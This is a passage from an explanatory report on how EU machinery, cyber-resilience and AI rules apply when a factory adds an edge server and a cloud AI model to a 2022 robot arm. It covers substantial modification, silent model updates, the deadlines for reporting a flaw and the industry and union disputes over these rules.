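Suppose the arm has loaded castings with an ordinary program since 2022, and in March 2027 the factory adds the edge server and the model. Under the Machinery Regulation, whoever makes a "substantial modification" becomes the manufacturer and must assess and certify the modified machine. A change, including a software change, qualifies only if the original manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

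Adding a planner that chooses among 12 tested skills behind the same fence probably doesn't meet that test, but replacing the fence with a laser scanner probably does, because the scanner has to be wired into the safety controller. The factory should write down its reasoning either way, since after an accident an inspector will want to see an assessment made before the change.

Apart from its reporting requirements, the Cyber Resilience Act applies to products sold before 11 December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies them after that date. Orrick notes that even such a modification doesn't oblige anyone to bring the entire product into compliance. Edge software that first goes on sale after the deadline must comply in full, even when it controls a robot from 2022.

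In the United States the same project would need no new certificate. The employer would still have to deal with any hazard it introduced.

#### A silent model update

Under the Commission's draft guidance, even a major change to a cloud-hosted model by its provider is not a substantial modification of the robot or software that relies on it, because the manufacturer of that product isn't responsible for the provider's service. The manufacturer therefore doesn't need a new conformity assessment each time the model changes. It may have to revise its risk assessment, and the draft encourages it to make sure that providers keep it informed.

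The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date for the businesses that build on them, but this does not guarantee a warning before each change. The factory's best protection is a contract that requires advance notice, perhaps 30 days. If the provider refuses, replaying recorded requests before each shift becomes the main way to detect an update.

#### A flaw in the edge software

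If a researcher tells the software supplier that a crafted message lets anyone on the network call a skill, the supplier should start work on a fix. It doesn't yet have to report the flaw, because the reporting duty covers only flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect the product's security. SCHUTZWERK cites the German cybersecurity agency's view that a published exploit doesn't trigger this duty if nobody has seen it used. On that reading, the critical PolyScope flaw would not have required a report while there was no evidence of attacks.

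On Tuesday a customer sends logs that suggest an intruder has used the flaw, and by 15:00 the supplier is reasonably certain. The deadlines in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting then apply:

1. By Wednesday at 15:00 the supplier submits an early warning.
2. By Friday at 15:00 it submits a full notification.
3. Once a fix is available, it has 14 days to send the final report. For a severe incident the limit is a month after the full notification.

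The supplier must also inform affected customers, which is how the factory should learn that it needs to close the port or install the fix. The duty covers software already in use, including versions the supplier no longer supports. *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) confirms that the EU's reporting platform opened on schedule on 11 September.

The factory may have its own NIS2 reporting deadline, which is separate and depends on what happened in the plant. If an intruder stopped the line for two days, both companies might have to file reports. The factory doesn't have to report a flaw that nobody has used against it.

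### What industry and its critics dispute

The reporting deadlines and the integrator's responsibility for a cell it sells are clear, but companies disagree more about the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity requirements. Four European associations, for makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials-handling equipment, asked the Commission to delay these requirements until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin. In its *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), CECIMO is concerned that companies will interpret the requirements differently because they must fit with other new laws. According to IBF Solutions, the associations also argue that manufacturers would have to do much of the work twice and that the technical standards would arrive only at the end of 2026. They estimate the cost at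 over €1 million for each platform architecture, and at up to €5 million extra for some manufacturers.

The European Trade Union Confederation opposes any delay to the new rules. It argues that the dangers of remote access to machines have been known for years, and that companies that have done nothing since the rules were announced would not use extra time to prepare.

The associations' complaint about the standards is fair, because companies can't design to standards that don't exist. Their cost figures are harder to judge because they come from the companies that would pay. The unions' claim about unwilling companies is a guess, but they are right that the basic hazard isn't new. Maggi and colleagues demonstrated it on an ABB arm in 2017. The legal outcome so far favours the unions. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists the July 2026 amendments to the Machinery Regulation,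 and none of them changes its starting date. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would amend the regulation again, on digitalisation and common specifications, so manufacturers should check the current text before January.

The associations had also asked for at least two more years for the rules on machine learning in safety functions, but they dropped that request in early 2026. Those rules apply to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and the associations complained that nobody had settled what this means. It is unclear whether a cloud model that stays fixed between updates qualifies. This matters little for the casting cell, whose model has no safety function, but a company that uses a model to detect people needs an answer before it can tell whether an outside body must assess its product.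 The unions consider this assessment crucial.

Moving machinery out of the AI Act was also contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standard-setting. The change spares manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules, but it makes protection depend on requirements that the European Commission has yet to write. If those requirements are late, the AI Act's own requirements will not apply to machinery in the meantime.

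The most important dispute for the casting cell is whether a cloud service counts as part of the product that uses it. DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025), from a technology industry association, argued that general-purpose cloud services should not. The Commission's draft largely agreed, which makes practical sense because a provider can't assess every machine that a customer might connect to its model. But this leaves the integrator responsible for the risks of a model it can't inspect. The provider can inspect the model, but owes the factory little beyond documentation and whatever the contract adds. An integrator can narrow that gap by connecting a model only if its provider promises notice of changes, prompt warning of break-ins and access to the records needed after an incident.
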